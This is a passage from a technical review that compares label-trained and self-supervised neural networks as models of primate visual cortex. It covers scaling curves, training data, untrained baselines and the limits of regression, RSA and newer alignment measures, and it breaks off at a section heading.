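A label might give a network information it could not learn from pictures, or it might only help the network find sooner the features it would have found anyway. Local Label Propagation seems to involve some of both. A single "strawberry" label can spread to other photographs only because training without labels has already placed photographs of similar fruit close together. The label adds information about which of many possible groupings people use, which is partly a matter of convention. That information is useful for predicting which objects people will confuse, but it may matter much less for predicting neural responses.

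For neural scores, the quicker route is the more likely explanation. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared networks with different designs, tasks and training images, and found that the features most similar to the human brain were those nearly all the networks shared. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. Features that only label-trained networks learn therefore can't contribute much to the overall match, though they could still matter in a small region.

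The body-selective areas are the best candidate for such an exception. A caption can state that one person is helping another, which is hard to work out from two crops of a photograph. But people see others help, chase and hand things over long before they can describe these actions, so video may contain the same information. If a label-free network trained on enough video of people still predicted activity in these areas less accurately than a caption-trained one, that would be good evidence that language adds something beyond what can be learned from seeing.

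## What determines the score, if not the training objective?

Networks with very different objectives can share most of the features that predict visual cortex activity, but their scores vary a good deal. The biggest differences come from whether a network was trained on varied photographs and how researchers fit it to the brain data. Size and architecture matter less, at least after long training.

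Comparisons of ready-made networks are poor evidence about what causes a network's score, because the networks usually differ in several ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf criticize earlier comparisons for this reason, including *A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024), and trained their own networks instead.

### More pictures and larger networks

Their suite runs from AlexNet to vision transformers, and it varies the width of one architecture, ResNet-18, from a sixteenth to four times the usual. The networks learned to classify photographs from ImageNet or from EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories such as "dog" and "table". Some trained on a full collection and others on as few as one photograph per category. The team scored all the networks on the public Brain-Score benchmarks for V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour.

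To describe how the scores depend on training, they fitted curves in which the score approaches a limit as computation increases:

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55/*c*⁰·¹⁶

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4/*c*⁰·⁰⁶

Here *c* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, divided by 10¹³. The first number in each formula is the limit, and the exponent sets how quickly the score approaches it. The formulas give these values:

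| Operations in training | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 10²² | 0.46 | 0.60 |

A hundred times more computation roughly halves the remaining distance to 0.48, but by 10²⁰ operations that distance is only 0.04. The behavioural curve keeps rising, but so slowly that, by the same formula, a score of 0.9 would take about 10³² operations. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested, so the prediction that behaviour will eventually become perfectly human-like is a long extrapolation.

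If these scores follow the squared scale that the Brain-Score platform seems to use, a limit of 0.48 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 70% of the ceiling, rather than about half.

More pictures helped more than more weights. When the team enlarged the networks but always used the full training set, the fitted limit was 0.44. When they increased the number of pictures, it was 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for EcoSet. They also fitted both factors together:

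shortfall from a perfect score = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training pictures, and *E* is the part of the shortfall that neither can remove. A larger network reduces only the second term, so it soon stops helping if the number of pictures stays the same. From this fit, they estimate that the best use of extra computation is to increase *D* in proportion to the 0.7th power of computation and *N* in proportion to the 0.3rd power. Ten times the computation would then go to about five times as many pictures and twice as many weights.

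The gains from extra computation were largest for behaviour, followed by IT, V4, V2 and V1. A study that tests only V1 would therefore find little benefit from training at scale, and a study of IT would find much more.

A similar pattern appears in networks that use no labels. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer. They compared these models with the NSD fMRI data and with magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head.

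In the largest version, with 7 billion weights, training raised the average correlation with the fMRI responses from 0.03 to 0.09. These are raw correlations averaged over a wide area of cortex, including regions at the front of the brain that respond only weakly to pictures; the best voxel reached 0.45. The score reached half its final value after 2% of the training, or about 800 million images. Regions near V1 reached their halfway point earliest, and prefrontal regions took much longer.

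Size had a consistent but small effect. Among four smaller versions, all trained on the same 1.7 billion images, the average correlation rose from 0.096 with 21 million weights to 0.107 with 1.1 billion. A network 50 times as large therefore had an average correlation about 11% higher, mostly because it predicted higher areas more accurately. It is unclear whether the trend continues beyond that size. The 7-billion-weight network's reported average was 0.09, lower than that of the smallest of the four, but the two analyses may have averaged over different voxels.

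Raugel and colleagues also compare the order of learning with brain development. The later the network came to match a region, the more that region's surface grows between infancy and adulthood (correlation 0.88). The regions matched last also have a thicker cortex and less myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals. However, a region's distance from V1 predicted the order slightly better (0.91), and any property that changes steadily from the back of the brain to the front would give a similar correlation, even if it had nothing to do with learning.

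### Which pictures?

More training pictures help only if they are varied. Gokce and Schrimpf trained networks on 1.2 million images of handwritten digits, about as many as ImageNet has, and training hardly improved the scores. By contrast, networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 11 million photographs, scored close to what the curves for the smaller collections predicted. Networks trained on Places365, which has 1.8 million pictures of scenes, scored below those curves.

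In all these comparisons the labels changed along with the pictures. A network trained on digits learns to tell ten digits apart, and one trained on Places365 learns to name kinds of scene. The low score for Places365 could come from the pictures or from the task of naming scenes. Konkle and Alvarez found that training contrastive networks on places instead of ImageNet only slightly reduced their match to human fMRI data, which hints that the task contributes. But they used other brain data and another architecture, so the two results are hard to compare.

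EcoSet's categories are much broader than ImageNet's, yet the fitted limits for the two collections differ by only 0.02. This gives no sign that the neural score depends much on how specific the labels are, but it isn't a clean test because the collections also contain different photographs.

*Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* makes a similar comparison in human brain regions that respond most to faces, bodies or scenes. With the architecture held constant, networks trained on ImageNet or Places365 predicted responses better than networks trained only on faces. This fits the poor result that Prince and colleagues found for face recognition, and suggests that even specialised regions draw on features best learned from varied pictures.

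DINOv3 provides the cleanest test of how training images affect the score, because it learns without labels and the images can be changed on their own. Raugel and colleagues trained the same 300-million-weight network separately on 10 million ordinary photographs from sources such as Instagram and street views, 10 million satellite images, and 10 million microscope images of cells. Training improved the match to the brain in every case, but ordinary photographs gave the best result, even in V1, where one might expect edges from any source to be enough.

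Raugel and colleagues suggest that ordinary photographs work best for training because they resemble what human brains have been exposed to. A simpler explanation is that they resemble the test pictures. The people in the scanner looked at photographs of everyday scenes, and training on images of cells does not require a network to learn features that distinguish such scenes. Showing people satellite images would help separate these explanations. If the brain's experience explains the result, the network trained on ordinary photographs should still predict the responses best.

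### Architecture and untrained networks

Some networks predict neurons' responses moderately well before training. In Gokce and Schrimpf's tests, convolutional networks such as ResNets and EfficientNets had fairly high neural scores with random weights, while vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, started lower. All of these untrained networks had behavioural scores close to zero.

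An untrained network can predict neural responses because each random filter still responds to a small part of the picture and to some patterns more than others. Stacked filters produce thousands of different features, and fitting an encoding model can find a combination of them that happens to vary with a neuron's responses. Random features do much worse on the behavioural test, which requires the network to separate objects using a limited number of labelled examples. Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, also point to evidence that a convolutional network's structure explains part of its match to the brain before any training.

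Untrained networks are therefore an essential baseline. If a trained network scores 0.40 and the same network with random weights scores 0.30, at most 0.10 of the score can be attributed to training. Without the untrained score, researchers can easily credit the training objective with what the architecture and the fitted mapping provide by themselves.

The benefit of a good starting architecture shrinks with training. CORnet-S, the shallow recurrent network, scored particularly well when trained on very few pictures, while vision transformers scored poorly. In their later study, Gokce and colleagues found that most of these differences shrank as the number of pictures grew, and that vision transformers could eventually overtake CORnet-S. A convolutional network is built to assume that the same local pattern matters everywhere in an image. A transformer has to learn more of this from pictures,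 so it needs more of them to reach a similar score.

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, measured how architecture, training and fitting interact. They used fMRI data from 24 people viewing 62 pictures of faces, bodies, objects and places. The nine convolutional networks had 8 to 201 layers and were trained on ImageNet labels. For the untrained versions, the team replaced each layer's weights with random numbers with the same average and spread.

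They used RSA, with and without fitting. To fit a layer, they first found its 100 strongest dimensions of variation in response to a separate set of natural photographs. They then gave each dimension a weight so that the layer's dissimilarities matched those in human IT as closely as possible. Finally they combined the layers in the same way, and tested the result on new pictures and new people. The "unfitted" scores leave out the weights within each layer but keep those for combining layers. The average shares of explainable variance were:

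| | Unfitted | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Trained | 0.19 | 0.48 |

(For unfitted trained networks, the paper gives 0.19 in one place and 0.21 in another.)

Training and fitting each add little to the score without the other. Training adds 0.07 to the score of an unfitted network, but 0.27 to that of a fitted one. Fitting adds 0.09 to the score of an untrained network and 0.29 to that of a trained one.

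After training and fitting, the nine architectures differed from one another no more than people did. Before fitting within layers, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than that. Neither depth nor classification accuracy predicted which networks matched IT best, although nine networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions* screened ready-made networks and found that deeper or recurrent ones predicted responses better than shallow ones, but those networks differed in more than depth.

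Storrs and colleagues did not test transformers or label-free networks, so their results support only the conclusion that design details matter little among convolutional classifiers. Their images also showed isolated objects on a grey background, which may be too easy a test to reveal finer differences.

### The brain data behind the mapping

Gokce and colleagues looked at three ways to improve a score: more training for the network, further training on brain recordings, and more brain recordings for fitting the mapping. Using more recordings to fit the mapping had the largest effect. On all the datasets they examined, each doubling of the number of pictures used for fitting raised the score by a roughly constant amount.

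With all available pictures, a linear mapping reached about 0.80 of the noise ceiling on TVSD and 0.69 on NSD. The fitted curves level off above 0.9 for TVSD, around 0.8 for NSD, and at a perfect score of 1 for the other four datasets, which come from fMRI, MEG and EEG. The extrapolation to 1 is unreliable because present scores on those four datasets are below 0.5, but current recordings are clearly too few to show the networks' best possible scores.

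Changing the form of the mapping made less difference. The team tried an attention-based mapping, which learns which parts of the image and which features to use for a given brain area. One version shared most of its weights across people or monkeys. Compared with a separate linear mapping for each subject, its results were mixed:

| Dataset | Linear | Shared attention |
|---|---|---|
| TVSD (macaque recordings) | 0.801 | 0.846 |
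| NSD (fMRI) | 0.693 | 0.724 |
| THINGS-fMRI | 0.458 | 0.487 |
| THINGS-EEG1 | 0.245 | 0.257 |
| THINGS-EEG2 | 0.447 | 0.434 |
| THINGS-MEG | 0.453 | 0.414 |
| Average | 0.516 | 0.527 |

The shared mapping used less than a tenth as many weights. Much of the relation between network features and brain responses therefore seems common across individuals.

Training the networks themselves on brain recordings helped even less. The team alternated ImageNet training with training to predict recorded responses, which raised a small vision transformer's average score from 0.529 to 0.535, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The gains usually carried over to other datasets, including ones from a different recording method, so they probably didn't come just from overfitting to one experiment. They were larger with recordings from higher visual areas. Two convolutional networks gained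 little or nothing.

A laboratory with twice as many recordings can therefore report a better score for the same network. If a classifier and a label-free network use the same recordings, the extra data should help both, and their ranking may not change. But when recordings are scarce, a tie is weaker evidence that the two networks are equally good, because the mapping may not have enough data to use features that only one of them has.

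### Does the number of features explain the score?

Another approach is to study the geometry of a network's features, regardless of how the network was built. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) examines whether networks predict brain activity better when their own activity varies along many independent dimensions or only a few.

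A layer may have thousands of units, but if they all rise and fall together, they carry only one piece of information. To count the dimensions that matter, researchers apply principal components analysis, which gives a variance λ for each independent direction of variation. The effective dimensionality is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

For a layer with three directions, this works out as follows:

| Variances | Effective dimensionality |
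|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 1.0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 1.5 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 2.9 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 |

Elmoznino and Bonner examined 568 layers from networks trained with and without labels and some untrained networks, mostly ResNets. Layers with a higher effective dimensionality tended to predict responses to new pictures better, both in macaque IT and in human fMRI. These layers were also better for learning new categories. Many researchers had expected good models of vision to have few dimensions, because recognising a cup from any angle means ignoring a great deal of variation, and a network that discards this variation should be more robust.

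Their explanation is partly statistical. Suppose that natural images have 100 useful features and that a brain area uses 20 of them. A network with 10 of the 100, picked at random, will share two with the brain area on average, while a network with 50 will share ten. The second network scores higher even though its objective did not favor the brain's features. If real networks work this way, a high score is weaker evidence that a network's objective resembles the brain's.

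In their simulations, however, dimensionality has this effect only when the networks differ widely in dimensionality and their features already have a reasonable chance of overlapping with the brain's. When networks differ mainly in which features they have, dimensionality no longer predicts the score.

The mathematics of the mapping suggests a further reason why these variances matter. The penalty in ridge regression affects weak features most. For a direction with variance λ, fitted on *n* pictures with penalty *α*, the method keeps this share of the weight that ordinary regression would give it:

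*n*λ / (*n*λ + *α*)

If *α* equals *n*, a direction with variance 8 keeps 89% of its weight, one with variance 1 keeps 50%, and one with variance 0.1 keeps 9%. With ten times as many pictures and the same penalty, the shares rise to 99%, 91% and 50%. Researchers choose the penalty separately for each dataset, so the figures will differ. But the formula shows how a network can contain the right feature and still score badly, because the feature varies too little for the mapping to use it. It also helps explain why more brain data reliably raises scores.

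A network therefore needs strong variation along the directions that the neurons respond to, not just a spread of variances. Two networks with the same effective dimensionality can have very different scores if one's dimensions encode background texture and the other's encode shape.

There are also reasons to doubt that dimensionality itself is the cause. Elmoznino and Bonner found that it is higher in trained networks than in untrained ones, higher in deeper layers, and higher after training on varied photographs than on indoor scenes. Training, depth and varied photographs could each improve neural prediction in other ways. Dimensionality still correlated with neural prediction when they controlled for depth and the number of weights, but a correlation across existing networks can't rule out every shared cause. The correlation was also weaker when they kept information about where in the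 image each feature appeared instead of averaging over positions.

The measure also depends on how the features are scaled. In the example with variances 8, 1 and 1, multiplying the two weaker features by about 2.8 makes all the variances equal and doubles the effective dimensionality to 3, even though the network has no new information. For this reason, Elmoznino and Bonner advise comparing only networks with similar architectures.

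*Representation Biases* raises a more general problem with using variance to measure importance. Networks tend to represent some features much more strongly than others, for instance because those features are simpler or more common in the training data. A feature with little variance may still matter to what the network does, so measures that favour strong features can misrepresent how similar a network is to a brain.

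The arrangement of the features may matter as well as their number. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* examines whether networks keep different kinds of information separate. In a factorised representation, changing an object's pose shifts the activity along one set of directions, and changing its identity shifts it along another. Across many datasets from monkeys and people, networks with more of this separation tended to match the brain better. Ignoring pose did not have the same benefit, and the networks that ignored it most predicted IT less well. This fits Yerxa and colleagues' finding that contrastive networks match IT better when training doesn't push them to discard everything the augmentations change.

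The importance of high dimensionality seems to conflict with Chen and Bonner's finding that fewer than ten dimensions per network account for most of its similarity to the brain. Storrs and colleagues also found that the match to IT stopped improving after about 50 dimensions in the one network they tested. The choice of measure may explain the difference. RSA compares the overall pattern of similarities between pictures, which gives most influence to a few strong dimensions, whereas encoding benchmarks predict each neuron separately and can use many weaker ones. A network could therefore need many dimensions to do well on an encoding benchmark but only a few to do well on RSA.

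### How much is left for the objective?

Gokce and Schrimpf's main suite contains only classifiers, so it can't show what would happen without classification training. They also trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, both with labels and with two label-free objectives, SimCLR and DINO (an earlier relative of DINOv3). For each architecture, the scores approached the same plateau under all three objectives.

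The transformer needed many more training steps to reach a given score with labels than with either label-free method, while the ResNet improved at a similar rate with all three objectives. Fewer steps don't necessarily mean less computation, because the label-free methods process at least two views of each picture.

The 2026 study is weaker evidence on this point than its size suggests. All 620 networks behind the fitted curves are classifiers. A separate check found DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP at similar levels, but it used only 12 ready-made networks, of which three were classifiers, six were trained on captions and three were trained without labels or captions. Gokce and colleagues also tested the video model V-JEPA 2 and Qwen3-VL, which processes both images and text. Their overall scores were close to those of a ResNet-152 classifier, but Qwen3-VL did best on the fMRI and MEG data, while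 an adversarially trained ResNet-152 did best on electrode recordings and EEG. With differences this small, which objective appears best can depend on the choice of datasets.

The studies use different scales, but expressing each effect as an approximate change in correlation allows a rough ranking:

| What changes | Comparison | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Training | DINOv3, untrained and trained | about +200% |
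| Fitting to brain data | Trained convolutional networks, before and after | +50% to 60% |
| Training | Convolutional networks after fitting, untrained and trained | about +50% |
| More brain data for the mapping | NSD, current score and predicted limit | about +15% |
| Size | DINOv3, 21 million and 1.1 billion weights | +11% |
| Form of the mapping | Linear and shared attention, six datasets | +2% |
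| Training on brain recordings | Small vision transformer | +1% |
| Architecture | Nine convolutional networks after training and fitting | No more than between people |
| Objective | Labels, SimCLR and DINO, same architecture | Same plateau |

The type of training image is harder to rank because its effect depends so much on which datasets are compared. Replacing ImageNet with handwritten digits removes most of the benefit of training, but replacing it with EcoSet changes the limit by 0.02.

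The last row applies only to objectives that already work well. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, the weakest objectives scored only about half as well in IT as the best. A poor objective can lower the score as much as skipping training altogether. In mouse cortex, one good objective also beat another. Nayebi and colleagues checked whether their contrastive AlexNet did better only because it trained on more heavily altered pictures. They trained a classifier with the same alterations and its scores did not improve, so in mice the advantage seems to come from the contrastive objective itself.

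## Does an equal score mean an equally brain-like network?

When researchers train one architecture on the same photographs with and without labels, the two networks usually get similar neural scores. Perhaps both have learned the features that the ventral stream uses. But the scoring method might also give similar scores to networks that work quite differently, in which case a tie would be weak evidence about labels. Several recent studies suggest that the scoring method explains at least part of the similarity.

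### How a linear mapping makes different networks look alike

An encoding model can rescale, combine or ignore the units in a layer. Suppose a neuron's response equals an object's roundness plus twice its size. One network has a unit for size (A) and a unit for roundness (B). Another has a unit for size plus roundness (C) and a unit for size minus roundness (D).

| Object | A | B | C | D | Neuron |
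|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 8 |
| Box | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Plate | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 13 |

The formulas 2A + B and 1.5C + 0.5D both predict the neuron perfectly, so the two networks get the same score, although only the first has separate units for size and roundness. With enough data, adding a thousand units that respond to the background would barely change either score, because the fit could give them weights near zero.

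This flexibility is reasonable because nobody knows which unit should correspond to which neuron, and later brain areas may themselves read IT through something like a weighted sum. But the score then shows only that a layer contains the right information in an accessible form, not how it organises that information or what else the layer contains.

RSA has a similar limitation, even though it involves no fitting. In the example, the distance between any two objects is √2 times as large in the second network as in the first, so the pattern of distances is identical and RSA scores the two networks as a perfect match.

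Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained networks on handwritten digits and deliberately changed how the units were organised in some of them by using an extra loss. RSA and two related measures showed no significant difference between the groups, even though the groups differed in their connections and in how well they coped with unfamiliar images. Digits are a simple case, so the experiment shows only that these measures can fail to detect such differences.

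### Forty-seven models and ten brains

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) examined how well standard scores distinguish between a wide range of networks. It compared 47 models with 19 visual areas in the BOLD Moments dataset, which contains fMRI data from ten people watching three-second clips. Twenty-six of the models were ResNet-50s from a collection trained on different tasks using the same indoor scenes. The rest included ImageNet classifiers, SimCLR networks, CLIP, video networks trained to name actions, and video models trained without labels.

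The team scored each model with ridge regression and with RSA, choosing its layers on one set of clips and testing them on another. V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting features of hidden parts of a video, ranked first overall on both measures. VGGT, a network trained to work out the three-dimensional structure of a scene, and two versions of CLIP followed closely. These models have little in common with V-JEPA 2 in objective, training data or design.

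To identify ties, the team repeatedly drew ten participants at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the top model's average score. Any model whose average fell within the middle 95% of these values counted as "effectively equivalent" to the best one. Most areas had several such models. The rule is lenient, because a model that scored slightly lower in every participant could still count as equivalent. Comparing the models within each participant might have separated some of them.

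The team also predicted each person's brain activity from another person's. With regression, the best models predicted activity as well as another person's brain did, or better, in almost every area, so the scores could show little about whether one model was more brain-like than another. This doesn't make the models as good as a brain, because one person's fMRI data are noisy and therefore predict poorly. The average of the nine other people's data predicted substantially better. RSA scores did not saturate in this way.

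The RSA scores below are fractions of the similarity between two people's brains. V1 and V4 are in the ventral stream, and the team groups V6 and FST with the dorsal and motion-related areas. The V-JEPA 2 scores are for its highest-ranked version.

| Network | Training | V1 | V4 | V6 | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Large video collection, no labels | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Counterfactual world model | Kinetics-400 clips, no labels | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
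| TimeSformer | Kinetics-400 clips, action labels | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Video Swin | Kinetics-400 clips, action labels | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, labels | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 with SimCLR | ImageNet, no labels | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

Comparing the two ResNet-50s is the fairest test of whether labels matter. The SimCLR version scores slightly higher in V1 and V4, and the classifier scores higher in V6 and FST. The differences are small and don't consistently favor either network, so this comparison is also a tie.

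The three networks trained on Kinetics-400 learned from the same clips, two with action labels and one without, a comparison that earlier video studies mostly lacked. The action classifiers match V4 better, and the label-free model matches V6 far better. This fits Sartzetaki and colleagues' conclusion that learning categories helps in higher areas, although V6 is an exception. The networks also differ in design, so labels may not be the cause of these differences. V-JEPA 2, which learned without labels, matches V4 much better than either action classifier, but it learned from far more video.

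V-JEPA 2's first place also depends on averaging over areas. In posterior IT, the ordinary ResNet-50 classifier scores 0.41 and V-JEPA 2 scores 0.34.

### Matching one area and its relations to the others

Höfling and colleagues then added a stricter requirement, that a network layer that models V1 should also match other brain areas to the same relative degree as V1 does. V1 activity in one person resembles V1 activity in another, but it also resembles V2 activity to some degree and face-area activity much less. They call this profile of similarities an alignment pattern.

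Suppose that V1 in one brain matches V1, V4 and a face area in another brain at 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2. Two networks each match V1 at 0.50:

| | V1 | V4 | Face area | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | |
| Network 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Network 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

An ordinary benchmark for V1 gives the two networks the same score, but the pattern shows that network 2's layer contains features of all three areas. That layer is therefore a less specific model of V1.

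In the real data, these patterns were very consistent across people and distinctive for each area. For six of the 19 areas, they also resembled the pattern of nerve-fibre connections in a separate sample of 1,065 people more than chance would predict. No model reproduced the patterns as well as another person's brain did. The models with the best ordinary scores often reproduced them poorly, and V-JEPA 2 had a low pattern correlation for most areas. When the team required a model to be equivalent to the best one on both the ordinary score and the pattern test, few models remained for most areas, and V-JEPA 2 no longer qualified for most areas.

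The test may have favoured the brains, because fMRI blurs the borders between neighbouring areas in every person but not in a network. This blurring could make two brains' patterns more alike. A layer could also have a low pattern correlation because it contains other features as well as the right ones. Still, the test shows that equal scores are possible despite large differences.

The patterns do not show that labels help, because V-JEPA 2, which learned without labels, also differs from the classifiers in size, input and training data. Höfling and colleagues draw no conclusion about labels from them. Comparing matched networks, such as the two ResNet-50s, would be more useful.

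### Changing the score without changing the function

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, found that a network's score can change a good deal while its outputs stay almost the same. If the score reflected the network's objective, it should stay about the same whenever the outputs do.

A network's hidden activity can change without changing its output. For example, if the output is the sum of two hidden units, a change to the weights could raise one unit by 3 and lower the other by 3 for every face, leaving the sum the same. Large networks allow a great many such changes.

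The team measured how far a changed network's outputs had moved from the original's:

*L* = ½ × average of ‖new output − original output‖²

For a small change in the weights, *δ*, this is approximately ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*. The Hessian matrix *H* describes how sensitive the outputs are to weight changes in each direction. Huang and colleagues looked for directions in which *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* is close to zero. They took a small step that would raise or lower the match to IT recordings, made a few corrections to restore the original outputs, and repeated this.

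They applied this to two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and scored the results with Brain-Score's IT data and regression method. At least 94% of the networks' top choices stayed the same:

| Network | Lowest IT score | Highest IT score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top model on the neural leaderboard | 0.618 | 0.719 | 0.101 |
| Smaller transformer, on held-out images | 0.546 | 0.627 | 0.081 |
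| Seven architectures, for comparison | | | 0.074 |

By this measure, changing one network's hidden activity changed its score at least as much as switching between architectures did. The scores for V1, V2 and V4 hardly changed, so the procedure had not simply made the network better or worse at everything.

The 0.101 figure overstates the effect because it was measured on the same images and recording sites that were used to guide the changes. On images and sites not used in the procedure, the first network's range was 0.039, about half the spread across architectures. That is still nearly twice the 0.021 gap between DenseNet-169 and AlexNet in the 2018 Brain-Score results, after their raw scores are divided by the same ceiling.

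The procedure also searched for extreme scores using neural data, which ordinary training never uses. It shows how far a score can move, but researchers would need to know how much scores usually vary between training runs before attributing a small difference to labels.

According to the goal-driven argument, a hard task should have few solutions, so we should expect less freedom than this. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) develops this idea and argues that, for minimal solutions to hard tasks, a good linear match implies that the individual units also match. If so, a flexible mapping would be less of a problem.

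Huang and colleagues' results partly support this. Among small networks trained to sort pictures into 7 to 100 classes, those trained on more classes had a smaller share of directions that preserved their outputs. But wider networks had a larger share, and even the smallest network on the hardest task had many such directions. The vision transformers that researchers compare with brains have tens of millions of weights or more, so they are probably far from minimal.

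### Predicting the network from the brain

An ordinary encoding model does not penalize a network for having features that the brain lacks. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, therefore reversed the prediction, using neurons to predict the activity of network units. They call this reverse predictivity.

Suppose the recorded neurons respond only to shape, while a network has some units for shape and others for the colour of the background. The network predicts the neurons well because the fit can give the background units no weight. In the reverse direction, the neurons predict the shape units but not the background units.

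The team used recordings from 288 IT sites in two macaques. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the 1,320 images were natural or realistic synthetic pictures of things such as bears, faces and cars. The fuller paper, *Reverse Predictivity*, reports that networks predicted IT neurons clearly better than the neurons predicted network units, whereas prediction from one monkey to the other worked about equally well in both directions.

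The 288 sites are a tiny sample of IT, so a network unit might be hard to predict only because the electrodes missed the relevant neurons. The monkey comparison is important because the recordings from each monkey are just as incomplete, yet they did not produce the same imbalance.

Muzellec and Kar found that the units that neurons could predict were better than the worst-predicted units at predicting how both people and macaques discriminated between objects. So the network seems to contain a brain-like part, along with much that has no counterpart in the recordings.

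*Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) tried to reduce the mismatch by retraining contrastive networks while controlling how quickly the variance falls from a layer's strongest direction to its weaker ones. The paper describes this decline with an exponent. With an exponent of 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with an exponent of 2 it has a hundredth. Larger exponents therefore concentrate the variance in fewer directions.

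Raising the exponent made the networks worse at predicting neural activity but much easier to predict from it. A combined score that penalises imbalance between the two directions rose from about 20% to 31%. This complicates Elmoznino and Bonner's finding that networks with more dimensions predict the brain better, since the brain may not share many of the extra dimensions.

Contrastive networks have this problem too, so training on labels can't be its only cause. It is still unknown whether a matched classifier would have a better or worse reverse score.

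### Which part of the response does a network predict?

Two networks can also reach the same score by predicting different parts of the brain's activity. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested for this with fMRI data from eight people who saw the same 515 NSD photographs several times.

For each visual area, they split the repeated showings into two halves and looked for patterns of activity across voxels that one half could reliably predict in the other. A few patterns dominated, with the first three accounting for 88.6% of the total weight. The team then checked how much of each pattern was present in the predictions made from a network or from another person's brain. Their summary for the first *k* patterns is

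coverage = Σ *ωⱼcⱼ* / Σ *ωⱼ*

where *ωⱼ* is how reliable pattern *j* is, and *cⱼ* runs from 0 (absent from the predictions) to 1 (fully present). If three patterns have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a network recovers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 of them, its coverage is 0.54 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.71.

Predictions from another person's brain covered 0.96 of the most reliable pattern and 0.87 of the first ten. The team compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same architecture and found 29 pairs whose prediction accuracy differed by no more than 0.01. In 23 of these pairs, the gap in average coverage was larger than in 90% of comparisons between equally accurate human brains. The trained network had the higher coverage in 21 of those 23 pairs.

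This result is striking because a trained and an untrained network should not count as equally good models. The result covers V1 through V4, where untrained networks often score well, so the problem may be smaller in higher areas. The study did not compare supervised with self-supervised training. But if prediction accuracy can fail to distinguish trained from untrained networks, it could also fail to distinguish two kinds of training, at least in early visual cortex.

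### Do units and neurons prefer the same things?

In the example with size and roundness, units with separate meanings and units with mixed meanings did equally well under a linear mapping. But the distinction may matter in the brain. For instance, some areas contain many neurons that respond to faces and few that respond to arbitrary mixtures of faces and scenes.

In *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) developed a measure that depends on such preferences. They broke the responses of a brain region into 20 components, each with a non-negative strength for every picture and a non-negative weight for every voxel. In the ventral stream, the most consistent components responded to faces, scenes, bodies, food and written words.

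The team ran this analysis 50 times and counted how often each pair of pictures produced their strongest response in the same component. They did the same with a network's units, then correlated the two sets of counts. In simulations, mixing the units' preferences lowered this correlation but hardly changed the RSA score.

The results for AlexNet and four people from NSD show how much the choice of measure can matter. The lateral stream runs along the side of the brain and is involved in processing movement and social information.

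| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear encoding, trained | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| Linear encoding, untrained | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| RSA, trained | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Sparse components, trained | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

AlexNet was trained to name objects, yet under linear encoding it models the dorsal stream at least as well as the ventral stream. The component measure gives the ventral stream a clear advantage, and the lateral and dorsal scores are close to those of an untrained network. This result depends on how the components are compared. When the team matched them one to one, the similarity was modest in all three streams.

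This study also compared networks trained with and without labels. Its seven networks, all trained on ImageNet, included classifiers, two ResNet-50s trained with contrastive learning and a vision transformer trained with DINO. Marvi and colleagues report similar patterns across all seven, and no notable differences between training objectives in what the components responded to. This is better evidence for parity between the two kinds of network than another tie in regression scores, because the measure can detect differences that regression misses. But the study covered only a few networks and used only still photographs, and the published figures emphasise AlexNet.

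### Different measures, different rankings

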